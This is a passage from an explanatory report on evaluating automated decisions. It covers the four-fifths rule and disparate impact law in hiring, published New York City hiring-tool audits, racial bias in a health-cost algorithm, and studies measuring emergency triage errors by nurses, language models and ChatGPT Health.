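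The scale argument gives a strong reason to measure errors, since a platform can't promise to get every post right, but a weaker reason to think that measuring them is enough. It doesn't justify withholding reasons from the people whose posts are removed, because software can send a specific notice as easily as a vague one. Human review is the expensive part, and its cost depends more on the number of complaints than on the number of posts. The Digital Services Act accordingly requires platforms to report error rates, give reasons and handle complaints. Huang's own distinction suggests that evaluators should count mistakes where the rule gives a clear answer and examine the justification where it doesn't. They also need to check how the platform decides which cases are clear, because a system that wrongly treats a parody as an obvious copy will never send it to a person for review.

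## Auditing hiring tools for discrimination

People who audit hiring tools mostly compare groups, because a rejected application rarely shows whether the applicant's race or sex played a part, whereas an evaluator can often check a moderation decision by reading the post. They divide each group's selection rate by that of the group selected most often, and check whether the result, called the impact ratio, is at least four-fifths.

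Such a comparison might bear on two prohibitions in US law. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal statute on job discrimination, forbids an employer to reject someone because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, which lawyers call disparate treatment. The other prohibition, on disparate impact, concerns neutral practices. The ratio is most relevant to disparate impact, but it covers only part of what a court has to decide in those cases.

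### The parts of a disparate impact claim

Suppose a warehouse company uses software that ranks applicants and marks them down for gaps in their work history. The company interviews 500 of 1,000 men and 350 of 1,000 women, so its interview rate for women is 0.7 times its rate for men. A woman who sues must prove the disparity and show that the software caused it. The company must then justify the software. If it does, she can still win by pointing to an alternative that works as well and burdens women less.

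| What someone must prove | Who must prove it | What the impact ratio contributes |
|---|---|---|
| A disparity between groups | The applicant | Its size, but not whether chance could explain it |
| A particular practice caused it | The applicant | Little, unless the figures isolate that practice |
| The practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity | The employer | Nothing |
| The employer refuses an equally effective practice with less impact | The applicant | A comparison of impact, but not of effectiveness |

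The applicant needs a suitable comparison group to show a disparity. *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (Watkins, McKenna and Chen, 2022) gives the example of women firefighters in Brooklyn. One could compare women's share of the workforce with their share of the population in Brooklyn or in all of New York City. Courts have rejected claims that used too broad a population.

The choice of comparison population can decide a discrimination case. In *Hazelwood School District v. United States* (1977), a suburban district near St Louis had hired 405 teachers over two years, of whom 15 were Black. Black teachers made up 15.4% of teachers in the county and city combined, but 5.7% in the county alone. At the first rate, about 62 of the hires would have been Black, more than six standard deviations above the actual number. At the second, about 23 would have been, less than two standard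 deviations above it. The Supreme Court sent the case back for a lower court to choose between the two figures. *Hazelwood* concerned a pattern of intentional discrimination, but the same problem arises in disparate impact claims.

As the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) recounts, workers at an Alaskan salmon cannery showed in *Wards Cove v. Atonio* (1989) that most cannery workers were nonwhite, while most workers in other jobs were white. The Supreme Court held that they also had to identify the practice that caused the disparity. In the warehouse example, the company might be hiring fewer women because it requires a forklift licence, in which case removing the software would not reduce the disparity. Under an exception in Title VII, a court may treat a whole decision process as one practice if the applicant can show that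 its elements cannot be separated for analysis. This exception could matter for a model whose inputs interact.

Once the applicant has proved causation, the employer must show that the practice is job-related for the position and consistent with business necessity. *Wards Cove* had left the burden of persuasion on this point with workers, but Congress moved it to employers in 1991. Federal guidelines accept evidence that scores predict or correlate with important parts of the work, that the test resembles the work, or that it measures a characteristic that matters for performance. The warehouse company would need evidence about whether people with gaps in their work history make worse warehouse workers, because the impact ratio doesn't measure that.

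The last part might depend on whether the software could ignore gaps more than two years old. If this change narrowed the disparity and the software still predicted performance equally well at no extra cost, the company's refusal to make it would support the claim. A ratio of 0.7 can therefore be lawful if the software is justified and nobody can identify a better alternative.

An audit that checks only the final selection ratio can also miss a violation at an earlier stage. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), 26 of 48 Black candidates for promotion passed a written test, compared with 206 of 259 white candidates, a pass-rate ratio of 0.68. The state then promoted 11 Black candidates and 35 white candidates, or 23% of the Black test-takers and 14% of the white ones. The Supreme Court held that this final result was no defence to a claim about the test, because Title VII protects individuals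 and the test had already excluded some of them.

### The four-fifths rule and statistical significance

The four-fifths rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978. Under the guidelines, enforcement agencies generally regard a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate. The EEOC, one of the four agencies, has called the rule "merely a rule of thumb". According to Watkins and colleagues, regulators with limited resources use the rule outside court, while courts give more weight to tests of statistical significance.

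These tests measure how easily chance alone could produce a gap. With selection rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ in groups of *n*₁ and *n*₂ people, and *p* for the overall selection rate, a common test calculates

*z* = (*p*₁ − *p*₂) / √(*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)).

The statistic *z* gives the gap in standard errors, and a gap of about two or more is unlikely to arise by chance. Unlike the impact ratio, *z* grows with the number of applicants, so the two can disagree.

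| Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio | Gap in standard errors | Four-fifths rule | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0.75 | 0.5 | Fails | No |
| 80 of 200 | 60 of 200 | 0.75 | 2.1 | Fails | Yes |
| 5,000 of 10,000 | 4,200 of 10,000 | 0.84 | 11 | Passes | Yes |
| 10,000 of 20,000 | 9,800 of 20,000 | 0.98 | 2.0 | Passes | Yes, narrowly |

In the first row, the employer had seven places to divide between two groups of ten. The most equal split possible, four and three, fails the four-fifths rule. In the third row, the employer passes, although 800 more women would have advanced if selected at the men's rate and chance is not a credible explanation for the gap.

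The last row shows that, with enough applicants, a difference of one percentage point becomes statistically significant even if it has little practical importance. An auditor therefore needs both the size of the gap and the strength of the evidence for it. Under the full text of the guidelines, a smaller difference can count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it rests on small numbers and isn't statistically significant.

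### How software turned the rule into a definition

Many developers have met the four-fifths rule without those qualifications. Watkins and colleagues trace the change to a 2015 computer science paper by Feldman and colleagues, *Certifying and Removing Disparate Impact*. It defined a dataset as having disparate impact if the rate of favourable outcomes in one group was at most 0.8 times the rate in the majority group. That differs from the guidelines in four ways:

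- Under the guidelines, a low ratio is evidence. In the definition, it is the whole finding.
- The guidelines cover employment decisions, while the definition covers any favourable outcome, such as a loan.
- The guidelines compare each racial, ethnic or sex group separately. The definition divides people into two groups.
- The guidelines use the group with the highest rate as the benchmark, while the definition uses the majority.

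The last change can reverse the result. Suppose an employer selects 40% of the majority and 60% of a minority. Under the definition, the ratio is 1.5 and there is no disparate impact. The guidelines would divide the majority's rate by the minority's, which gives 0.67, below the threshold. The difference matters because Title VII protects majorities too.

The result also depends on which outcome the programmer counts. A tool that advances 98% of men and 96% of women has an impact ratio of 0.98, but it rejects 2% of men and 4% of women, so women are twice as likely to be rejected.

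Six of the seven fairness toolkits that Watkins and colleagues examined suggested the 80% threshold. Aequitas classified any disparity measure between 0.8 and 1.25 as fair, and applied that range to other statistics such as false positive rates. Audit-AI described 0.8 as a legal requirement that the EEOC enforced. IBM's AI Fairness 360 used the threshold in a tutorial about medical spending. Microsoft's Fairlearn suggested no threshold and included a warning against moving measures from one setting to another. One data scientist who found no threshold there took 80% from IBM's toolkit instead.

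By February 2022, people had downloaded these toolkits at least 600,000 times. That figure doesn't measure how many users made legal claims with them, and the documentation may have changed since. But with that many downloads, the confusion is probably not limited to one paper.

Some of the toolkits also offer a "disparate impact remover", which alters the data until the ratio improves. In hiring, this could itself be illegal, because a 1991 amendment to Title VII forbids employers to adjust test scores, or use different cut-off scores, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. For example, raising one group's scores to reach a ratio of 0.8 could satisfy the software's check but violate the amendment.

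### New York City's published audits

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, has produced the largest public collection of hiring audits. The law bars employers from using certain automated tools for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has examined the tools within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates.

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues searched for every audit published by early November 2024. The search took hundreds of hours because they knew of no official collection. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, covering about 2% of the Fortune 500. That share does not prove widespread evasion, because employers have considerable freedom to decide whether their tools fall under the law. Wright and colleagues, who ran an earlier search, used the term "null compliance"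 for this situation, in which an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer broke the law or was exempt.

Fifty-three percent of the audits reported at least one impact ratio below 0.8. All the low ratios involved race, either alone or combined with sex. This is compatible with Wright and colleagues' finding that 96% of 386 ratios from 13 audit reports exceeded 0.8, because those reports had about 30 ratios each. If each ratio independently had a 4% chance of falling below 0.8, a report with 30 of them would have about a 71% chance (1 − 0.96³⁰) of containing at least one low ratio. Some of the groups are also tiny, so a low ratio may reflect only a few people.

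The figures also have problems that more applicants wouldn't solve. The law lets auditors pool data from several employers that use the same tool. Suppose one employer selects 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.6. Other employers using the tool select 5,000 of 10,000 men and 5,000 of 10,000 women. If an auditor pools all these records, the ratio is 0.996. The first employer can publish that figure, even though it depends almost entirely on other employers' hiring.

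In theory, an employer can rely on an audit that contains none of its own data, and readers often cannot tell whether this has happened. Gerchick and colleagues found that JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington had posted audits of tools from the vendor HireVue with matching results, and thought the results probably came from the same underlying analyses.

Auditors may use test data when there are too few real records for a statistically significant audit. Only 16% of reports used test data, and some of that data could not have revealed bias. One auditor generated applicants' scores with a random-number function. Because random scores have no connection to race or sex, about half of each large group would score above the median and every ratio would be close to 1, even if the tool being audited rejected every woman.

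The required measure can also use a different cut-off from the one the employer sets. When a tool gives scores, the audit reports the share of each group that scores above the median. Suppose a tool scores 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and 500 of each are above the median. The published ratio of the women's share to the men's is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 200, and 150 of them are men, the ratio at the employer's cut-off is 50/150 = 0.33.

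Some auditors also miscalculated the ratio. The law defines the benchmark as the group with the highest selection rate, so the ratio cannot exceed 1, but 54% of the audits contained one that did. Gerchick and colleagues attribute this mostly to different views about which groups could serve as the benchmark. The law also lets auditors omit ratios for groups that make up less than 2% of the data, which often removed Native American and Pacific Islander applicants from the results.

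### What missing data can hide

Applicants often don't state their race or sex. In 83% of the audits, this information was missing for some of the people the tool evaluated, and in several it was missing for far more people than had supplied it. The law requires auditors to report how many applicants' data is missing, but auditors leave those applicants out of the ratio.

Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, so the women's selection rate is 0.90 of the men's. It also assesses 60 applicants of unknown sex and selects 30 of them. In the worst case for women, all 30 selected were men and all 30 rejected were women. The tool would then have selected 80 of 130 men and 45 of 130 women, a ratio of 45/80 ≈ 0.56. In the opposite case, it would have selected 75 of 130 women and 50 of 130 men, and the men's rate would be about 0.67 of the women's.

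These are limits, and the truth is probably somewhere between them. It is more useful to ask how uneven the unknown group would have to be to change the conclusion. If 30 of the unknown applicants were women and the tool selected *w* of them, the ratio of the women's rate to the men's would be

(45 + *w*) / (80 − *w*).

This falls below 0.8 when *w* is 10 or less, which means the tool selected at least 20 of the 30 unknown men. An auditor would need a reason to think the unknown applicants differed that much from the others, but such a difference is plausible, because people may be more willing to state their sex or race when they expect it won't harm them.

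Gerchick and colleagues used a simpler method, because audits often lack the details needed for this one. For each group in turn, they assumed that all *x* applicants with missing information belonged to it. If the tool had selected *s* of the group's *n* known applicants, its true selection rate would lie between

*s* / (*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*) / (*n* + *x*).

The researchers divided both limits by the rate of the most selected group. In the example, the lower limit is (45/160)/0.5, which is also 0.56. By this method, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. When they instead assumed that the unknown applicants had the same demographic mix as the known ones, that share fell to 28%.

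Neither percentage is an estimate of how many tools had a disparate impact. The method assumes the worst about each group's unknown applicants and leaves the other groups' rates unchanged, which can make the limits too wide or slightly too narrow. But many of the published ratios were compatible with both passing and failing, which readers could not tell from the ratio alone.

### Publishing an audit and avoiding discrimination

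Local Law 144 requires employers to measure and publish the impact ratios of their hiring tools, but it doesn't set a minimum ratio. The duty not to discriminate comes from other laws. An employer can therefore comply with Local Law 144 with a ratio of 0.4, as long as it publishes the figure. Failing to publish can break the law even if the tool is perfectly fair.

| | Publishes the required audit and notices | Does not publish them |
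|---|---|---|
| Tool discriminates unlawfully | Keeps Local Law 144, breaks discrimination law | Breaks both |
| Tool does not discriminate | Keeps both | Breaks Local Law 144 only |

News coverage blurred this difference when the law took effect. Gerchick and colleagues quote outlets that said the law made companies prove their software was free of racial and gender bias. Some vendors made similar claims. One wrote that its audit had ensured that "any biases" did not influence its screening features, but the public version of the audit apparently omitted the number of applicants in each group and the number with missing information. One auditor gave "passes" to tools even though the vast majority of their applicants had no recorded demographics. The researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

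A published audit can still help enforce discrimination law, since a rejected applicant who sees a low ratio may investigate. But this gives employers a reason to avoid publishing, especially when few people check whether they have. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforced Local Law 144. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

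The department relied heavily on complaints and had received two in the first two years. The Comptroller's staff placed test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 helpline, and 75% of them never reached the right place. Applicants may not know that software rejected them, so complaints would probably be rare even if breaches were common. The Comptroller's findings show that the official record was a poor guide to compliance even with the simpler duties of publication and notice. Because the findings concern only those duties, they don't show that 17 tools discriminated.

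### The dispute over disparate impact

The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel issued an opinion on 9 June 2026 that the Uniform Guidelines are unconstitutional. It argues mainly that employers will make decisions by race to avoid statistical disparities. The leading example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which the Supreme Court held that New Haven's fire department unlawfully discriminated by discarding the results of a promotion exam because white candidates had done better.

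The opinion accepts disparate impact only as a way to find practices that are likely to involve intentional discrimination. It makes three changes to how the EEOC has applied the statute:

- An employer need only show that a practice is a rational way to serve a valid business purpose. Tests and background checks count as job-related unless someone shows otherwise.
- The applicant must prove that the specific practice caused the disparity, and must plead facts to support this from the start.
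- The applicant must identify an alternative that causes less disparity and serves the employer's purpose just as well, including on cost.

The first change matters most for automated tools. The warehouse company's tool would have a ratio of 0.7 under either approach, but under the older one the company might need a study of whether gaps in work history predict poor performance. Under the opinion, it might be enough that an employer could reasonably prefer applicants with steady work histories.

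The Office of Legal Counsel also objects to the paperwork. It counts 34 essential documentation requirements for one kind of validation study, 25 for another and 19 for the third, and argues that this burden pushes employers towards quotas. That is plausible for a small company, but the opinion relies on legal sources and the New Haven case and gives no data on how often employers adopt quotas in response.

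Opponents can cite *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the case that established disparate impact doctrine. The lower courts had found no discriminatory intent, but the Supreme Court held that this did not excuse job requirements that excluded Black workers and had no significant relation to performance. The Office of Legal Counsel replies that there was a serious risk of intentional discrimination because Duke Power had rigidly segregated jobs and introduced a written test on the day Title VII took effect. The workers might therefore have won under a test of likely intent, but the Court did not rely on intent. Congress also wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991.

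Burrows, the former EEOC chair, replies that automated tools can reject qualified people for reasons that nobody, including the employer, can adequately explain. A rule limited to likely intent seems badly suited to a model that has learned a harmful pattern without anyone intending it. However, an employer that can't explain what its tool measures may also struggle to show that the tool is rational, so that rule might still apply to some opaque tools.

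The opinion guides federal agencies, but courts don't have to follow it. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) stresses that Title VII's disparate impact provisions remain in force and that private plaintiffs can still sue under them. The opinion doesn't address disparate impact claims about age, which fall under a separate statute.

The EEOC planned to issue a final rule in November 2026 rescinding its interpretive guidelines, including the four-fifths rule, effective January 2027. Law360 reported a White House review in October, but it does not appear to have led to a final rule by early December. The EEOC is handling the guidelines' recordkeeping requirements separately and on a slower schedule.

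Other agencies have moved faster. In July, OPM, the federal government's personnel office, announced that it was removing references to the guidelines from its hiring rules. The U.S. Department of Labor rescinded its regulations for federal contractors that were based on a revoked executive order, effective 26 October. Crowell & Moring's *OFCCP Completes Overhaul of Federal Contractor Compliance Framework* lists Part 60-3 among the rescinded rules, and Littler's *OFCCP Proposes New Rules* identifies that part as the department's copy of the guidelines.

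The EEOC has also voted 2–1 to stop collecting employers' figures on race and sex, Hsu (2026) reported on 8 December in *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race*. The EEOC had used these annual reports for six decades to look for signs of discrimination, though nobody could calculate a hiring tool's impact ratio from them because they covered the workforce, not applicants. Local Law 144 defines its racial and sex categories by reference to the same reports, so the city may need to define them itself.

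| Rule | Position in early December 2026 | What it means for an employer |
|---|---|---|
| Title VII on disparate treatment | In force | May not reject people because of race, sex or another protected characteristic |
| Title VII on disparate impact | In force, though the Justice Department reads it narrowly | Private plaintiffs can still sue |
| EEOC's Uniform Guidelines | Rescission planned, apparently not final | The four-fifths rule remains an agency guideline for now |
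| Labor Department's copy of the guidelines | Rescinded from 26 October | No longer applies to federal contractors |
| State and local laws | In force, and stricter in some places | May have to publish audits or meet a separate disparate impact standard |

National Law Review advises employers to keep their validation studies. The guidelines gave employers an accepted way to prove that a test was job-related, and courts may still find those methods persuasive. Rescinding the guidelines would therefore remove a well-known way to establish a defence, but employers could still face the claims it was meant to answer.

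### The case for a simple threshold

A fixed number lets an agency check thousands of employers with a spreadsheet, and lets employers tell in advance whether they are likely to attract attention. A full disparate impact case requires statisticians, evidence about the job and perhaps years in court. If an agency had to prove every element before opening an inquiry, it would open very few. Kaplow's argument for rules over standards applies well here because employers make so many similar decisions.

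The 0.8 threshold works much better for large employers than for small ones. Suppose a tool gives every applicant, male or female, a 30% chance of selection. If 20 men and 20 women apply, chance alone will put one sex's selection rate below 0.8 times the other's about 62% of the time. With 1,000 of each, this happens in about one in 1,000 audits. A sensible screen would therefore set a minimum number of applicants or include a significance test, which would take little extra work.

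A threshold is more useful for choosing which employers to investigate than for clearing them. An agency can correct a false alarm when it looks at the evidence, but it may never look at an employer that passes. Employers and vendors can also learn to pass by choosing favourable data or reporting the rate at a cut-off nobody uses. If 0.8 were the only test, the agency would not investigate the earlier example of 5,000 men and 4,200 women.

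New York's experience also weakens the claim that simple duties are self-enforcing. Anyone can check whether a company has posted an audit, but the city found one problem where the Comptroller's staff found at least 17. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers submit audits to a public repository, keep old versions available and use a standard machine-readable format. To be useful, each audit would also need to report how many people in each group applied and were selected at the cut-off the employer uses, including those whose group is unknown. Anyone could then calculate the ratio, its significance and the effect of the missing data, though a claim of compliance would still need evidence about the job and the alternatives.

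## Testing medical triage against patients' needs

Hospitals record diagnoses, operations and deaths, so they have better evidence than employers do about the people they rank low. Researchers can therefore compare a medical score with something close to the need it is meant to represent.

Triage means sorting patients by urgency when staff can't see them all at once. Health systems face a similar problem when they choose patients for the extra-care programmes described earlier. Three norms apply to both, and they differ in legal status in the United States.

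| Norm | Where it comes from | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Give equal priority to equal need | Mainly professional ethics: the American Medical Association's code tells doctors to allocate scarce care by medical need | How to compare patients with different illnesses |
| Do not delay urgent care | Partly law: the Emergency Medical Treatment and Labor Act of 1986 (EMTALA) makes hospitals screen people who come to an emergency department and stabilise emergencies | How long an urgent patient may wait, which professional guidance covers |
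| Do not discriminate | Law: Title VI of the Civil Rights Act covers race, colour and national origin, and section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act adds sex, age and disability | When an unintended disparity is unlawful |

Courts applying EMTALA have generally asked whether the hospital screened a patient as it would screen others with similar symptoms. A nurse who honestly misjudges a patient's urgency may therefore commit malpractice without breaching EMTALA. The act does not apply to companies that run chatbots.

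The Supreme Court held in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that private plaintiffs under Title VI must prove intentional discrimination, whereas job applicants can sue employers over disparate impact. A ranking that unintentionally puts sick Black patients behind healthier White ones can therefore violate medical ethics without giving the Black patients a claim under Title VI.

### Predicting costs instead of needs

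The first section's medical example comes from *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019), the founding study of this problem, which tested a commercial algorithm against the norm of equal priority for equal need. The researchers worked with a large academic hospital and studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients from 2013 to 2015. They had a level of access to a commercial product that is rare for outsiders, with the algorithm's inputs and scores as well as the patients' later diagnoses, laboratory results and costs.

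Each year the algorithm used a patient's insurance claims, but not their race, to calculate a risk score. Its training label was the patient's total medical spending in the following year. The hospital automatically put patients above the 97th percentile forward for its extra-care programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

The researchers checked whether the scores were calibrated, meaning that patients with the same score have the same average outcome whatever their race. With *R* for the score and *Y* for the outcome, calibration requires

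E[*Y* | *R*, Black] = E[*Y* | *R*, White].

When *Y* was cost, Black and White patients with similar scores had roughly equal outcomes. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients cost $35,541 and White patients $34,059. An auditor who checked only the cost label would have found no substantial bias.

When *Y* was health, Black and White patients with the same score differed widely. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, and White patients had 3.8. At any given score, Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol.

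The reason was that Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several causes, including poverty, discrimination and distrust of doctors. To see how this affects the ranking, suppose a health system spends $2,000 a year on each chronic condition of a White patient, and $1,800 less in total on a Black patient who is equally ill. A White patient with four conditions costs $8,000, while Black patients who cost that much have 4.9 conditions on average. A perfect prediction of cost would give them all the same score.

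To measure the disparity, the researchers simulated a different selection. They replaced White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it until the patients at the margin were equally sick. At the 97th percentile, this raised the share of selected patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used patients' recorded conditions, which are not available to any algorithm in advance, so 46.5% is not a forecast of what a better algorithm would achieve.

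A second experiment comes closer to that. The researchers trained three new models in the same way but with different labels, and looked at the 3% of patients each one ranked highest.

| What the model predicted | Share of all costs in its top 3% | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in its top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
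| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model did best on its own label, and none did badly on the others. A developer could have defended any of the models as accurate, yet the share of Black patients nearly doubled from the first row to the last. The number of chronic conditions is also a proxy, because it doesn't measure how much a patient would gain from the programme. Obermeyer and colleagues note that health systems assume that the neediest patients benefit most.

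Doctors made most of the final enrolment decisions and could have corrected the ranking, but their review did little, if anything, to reduce the disparity. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Random choice among patients with similar scores would have produced 18.3%, and the difference was not statistically significant. If doctors had instead chosen the patients with the worst predicted health within each band of scores, 26.9% of those enrolled would have been Black.

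The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and got the same result, so the finding was probably not peculiar to one hospital. At equal scores, Black patients in that dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. A new label that combined health with cost cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. Obermeyer and colleagues presented this as a first step, with changes to the product still to come.

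In October 2019, New York's insurance and health departments asked UnitedHealth Group, whose subsidiary Optum sold the algorithm, to show that the algorithm was not discriminatory or stop using it. In 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services issued a rule under section 1557 that required hospitals to make reasonable efforts to identify tools for care decisions that use race, sex, age or similar traits as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. The algorithm did not use race, so a hospital following the rule would have identified it only because it used age and sex.

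### How to establish the right urgency

Emergency departments need a ranking within minutes. More than 70% of those in the United States use the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), which sorts patients into five levels. A nurse works through these questions:

1. Does the patient need an immediate life-saving intervention? If so, the patient is level 1.
2. Is the situation high-risk, is the patient newly confused, or is the patient in severe pain or distress? If so, the patient is level 2.
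3. How many types of resource, such as blood tests, scans or intravenous fluids, will the patient need? Two or more means level 3, one means level 4 and none means level 5. A level 3 patient with dangerous vital signs may move up to level 2.

Staff should see level 1 patients immediately and level 2 patients within ten minutes. The scale sets no time limit for the other levels, which depend more on expected workload than on urgency. So a patient with a complicated but stable problem can correctly rank above one with a simple problem.

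To count mistakes, researchers need to know each patient's true urgency. *Diagnostic test accuracy of the Emergency Severity Index* (Wandl, Kellerer and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 27 studies and found no generally accepted standard for determining it, so researchers choose among four substitutes.

| Standard | The correct level is | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | The one a nurse or doctor gave at the time | It repeats that person's mistakes |
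| Expert review | The one trained reviewers give | Reviewers are costly and can disagree |
| Care received | The one that fits the treatment and tests the patient had | It treats the care given as the care needed |
| Later outcome | High if the patient died or went to intensive care | It misses emergencies that prompt treatment resolved |

If staff treat a diabetic patient's dangerously low blood sugar with a sugar injection and the patient goes home an hour later, the case was urgent judged by the care received but not by the later outcome. Judging by outcome can also make good triage look like a mistake, because a patient whom early treatment keeps out of intensive care is counted as never having been urgent.

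The measured error can change greatly with the standard used. Wandl and colleagues counted patients as critically ill if they died or were admitted to intensive care, and found that ESI missed about one in five of them. *The Diagnostic Evaluation of the SINEH Cardiopulmonary Triage Scale* compared ESI levels with where 145 patients with chest pain or breathlessness went after the emergency department. ESI was wrong by that standard for 66.8% of them, nearly always because it rated them too urgent. *Implementation and performance of the South African Triage Scale* found that published rates of under-triage, in which a patient is rated less urgent than their condition requires, ranged from 0.3% to 16% for that scale. The studies used different methods, so these rates can't show which hospitals did better.

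Expert review was the usual method in earlier research and is still used. *Reducing Mis-triage in Emergency Departments (RemEDy)*, a study protocol, describes a plan for trained experts to watch triage at seven centres and record the correct level on the spot. The experts would see what the nurse saw, including pain and confusion that records capture poorly.

### How often people get it wrong

The largest study of human triage judged it by the care that patients received. *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2023) analysed 5.3 million adult visits to 21 hospitals in northern California between 2016 and 2020. A team of emergency doctors and nurses wrote rules for working out the correct ESI level from each patient's treatment. Pairs of clinicians then reviewed 200 records without seeing the levels the rules assigned, and agreed with those levels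 96% of the time.

By these rules, staff rated 28.9% of patients too urgent and 3.3% not urgent enough. Among the sickest patients, those who needed a life-saving intervention within an hour of arrival, staff under-triaged 60.9%. They put most of those under-triaged patients at level 2, so they should still have seen them within ten minutes. More alarmingly, staff put 14.1% of the sickest patients at levels 3 to 5.

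These patients barely affect the overall rate because there were only about 28,400 of them, or one in every 190 visits. If staff had under-triaged every one, the overall rate would have risen from 3.3% to 3.5%. A hospital that reported only the overall rate could stop recognising its most critical patients, and the rate would barely change.

The rules also use information from after triage, when some patients got worse in ways no nurse could have predicted. Of the level 3 patients who should have been level 2 because of a drug they received, nearly half had been given concentrated sugar, as in the example of the diabetic patient. Sax and colleagues judge that about two-thirds of the under-triaged visits may have been less clinically important.

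Black patients had an 18.5% higher risk of under-triage than White patients after adjustment for age, vital signs, other illnesses and similar factors. They also had a 4.6% higher risk of over-triage. Triage was therefore less accurate for Black patients in both directions, which is evidence that patients with equal need were not treated equally. These results don't establish why the nurses' judgments differed, which the law on intentional discrimination would require.

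### Language models in the emergency department

Studies of language models often score them on agreement with clinicians. In *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?*, Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues (2026) gave seven models the records of 39,375 patients at a Greek university hospital and compared the models' ESI levels with the doctors'. The best models matched the doctors about 62% of the time. On a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more heavily, DeepSeek v3.1 scored 0.467 and GPT-5 in its fast mode scored 0.176.

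These figures are weak evidence of how often a model was wrong. If the Greek doctors made as many mistakes as the Californian staff, which is only a guess, the two-error inequality puts the best models' true error rate between 6% and 71%. The models also date from 2025 and were each tested with a single prompt and no tuning.

It may be easier to ask a model which of two patients is sicker. Narang, Addo and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing acuity in pediatric emergency department triage*, did this with GPT-5-mini, using notes from 228,104 children's visits. The model picked the higher-acuity child 73% of the time and did better when the two children differed more in acuity. That is useful for ordering a queue, but the 73% average again combines critical patients with many routine ones.

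### Chatbots that advise patients at home

When a chatbot advises people at home, no nurse is there to catch its mistakes. In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health to give such advice, and within days Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested it in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. They wrote 60 patient descriptions and ran each in 16 versions that varied race, sex, barriers to care, and whether a friend or relative had played down the symptoms. The chatbot had to choose one of four levels of urgency. Three doctors judged that half of the descriptions had a single correct level.

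| Correct advice | Responses | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 128 | 35.2% | 64.8%, all too urgent |
| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93.0% | 7.0% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 76.9% | 23.1% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6%, all not urgent enough |

In the other half, the doctors accepted either of two neighbouring levels, and 96% of the responses were within that range. Across both halves, about 81% of the 960 responses were acceptable. If the chatbot had missed all 64 emergencies, that figure would still have been about 78%.

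The 64 emergency responses covered only two conditions, asthma attacks and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 misses. In a separate test of four textbook emergencies, including stroke and anaphylaxis, the chatbot missed none in 128 responses. The result is therefore strong evidence that the chatbot fails on particular cases, but much weaker evidence that it fails on emergencies in general.

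In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues argue that the test produced much of the 52%. Ramaswamy's prompt required the chatbot to answer with a letter from A to D and did not let it ask questions. Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave the four basic emergency descriptions to six other models in several formats. With the original prompt, the models under-triaged 17% of the time. The rate was 50% when the same facts came in a patient's words and the models answered freely, and 21% when they had to answer the same messages with a single letter.

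All the free answers that counted as under-triage advised the patient to get care the same day. The scale had no level between "within 24–48 hours" and "now", so the scorers chose the lower one. In many answers, the advice also depended on a check, such as going to the emergency department if a blood sugar reading was high. Whether that advice delays urgent care depends on whether the patient has a meter and follows the instruction, which a single-message test can't show. Each format also produced new answers, so the experiment can't separate changes in the advice from changes in how it was scored.

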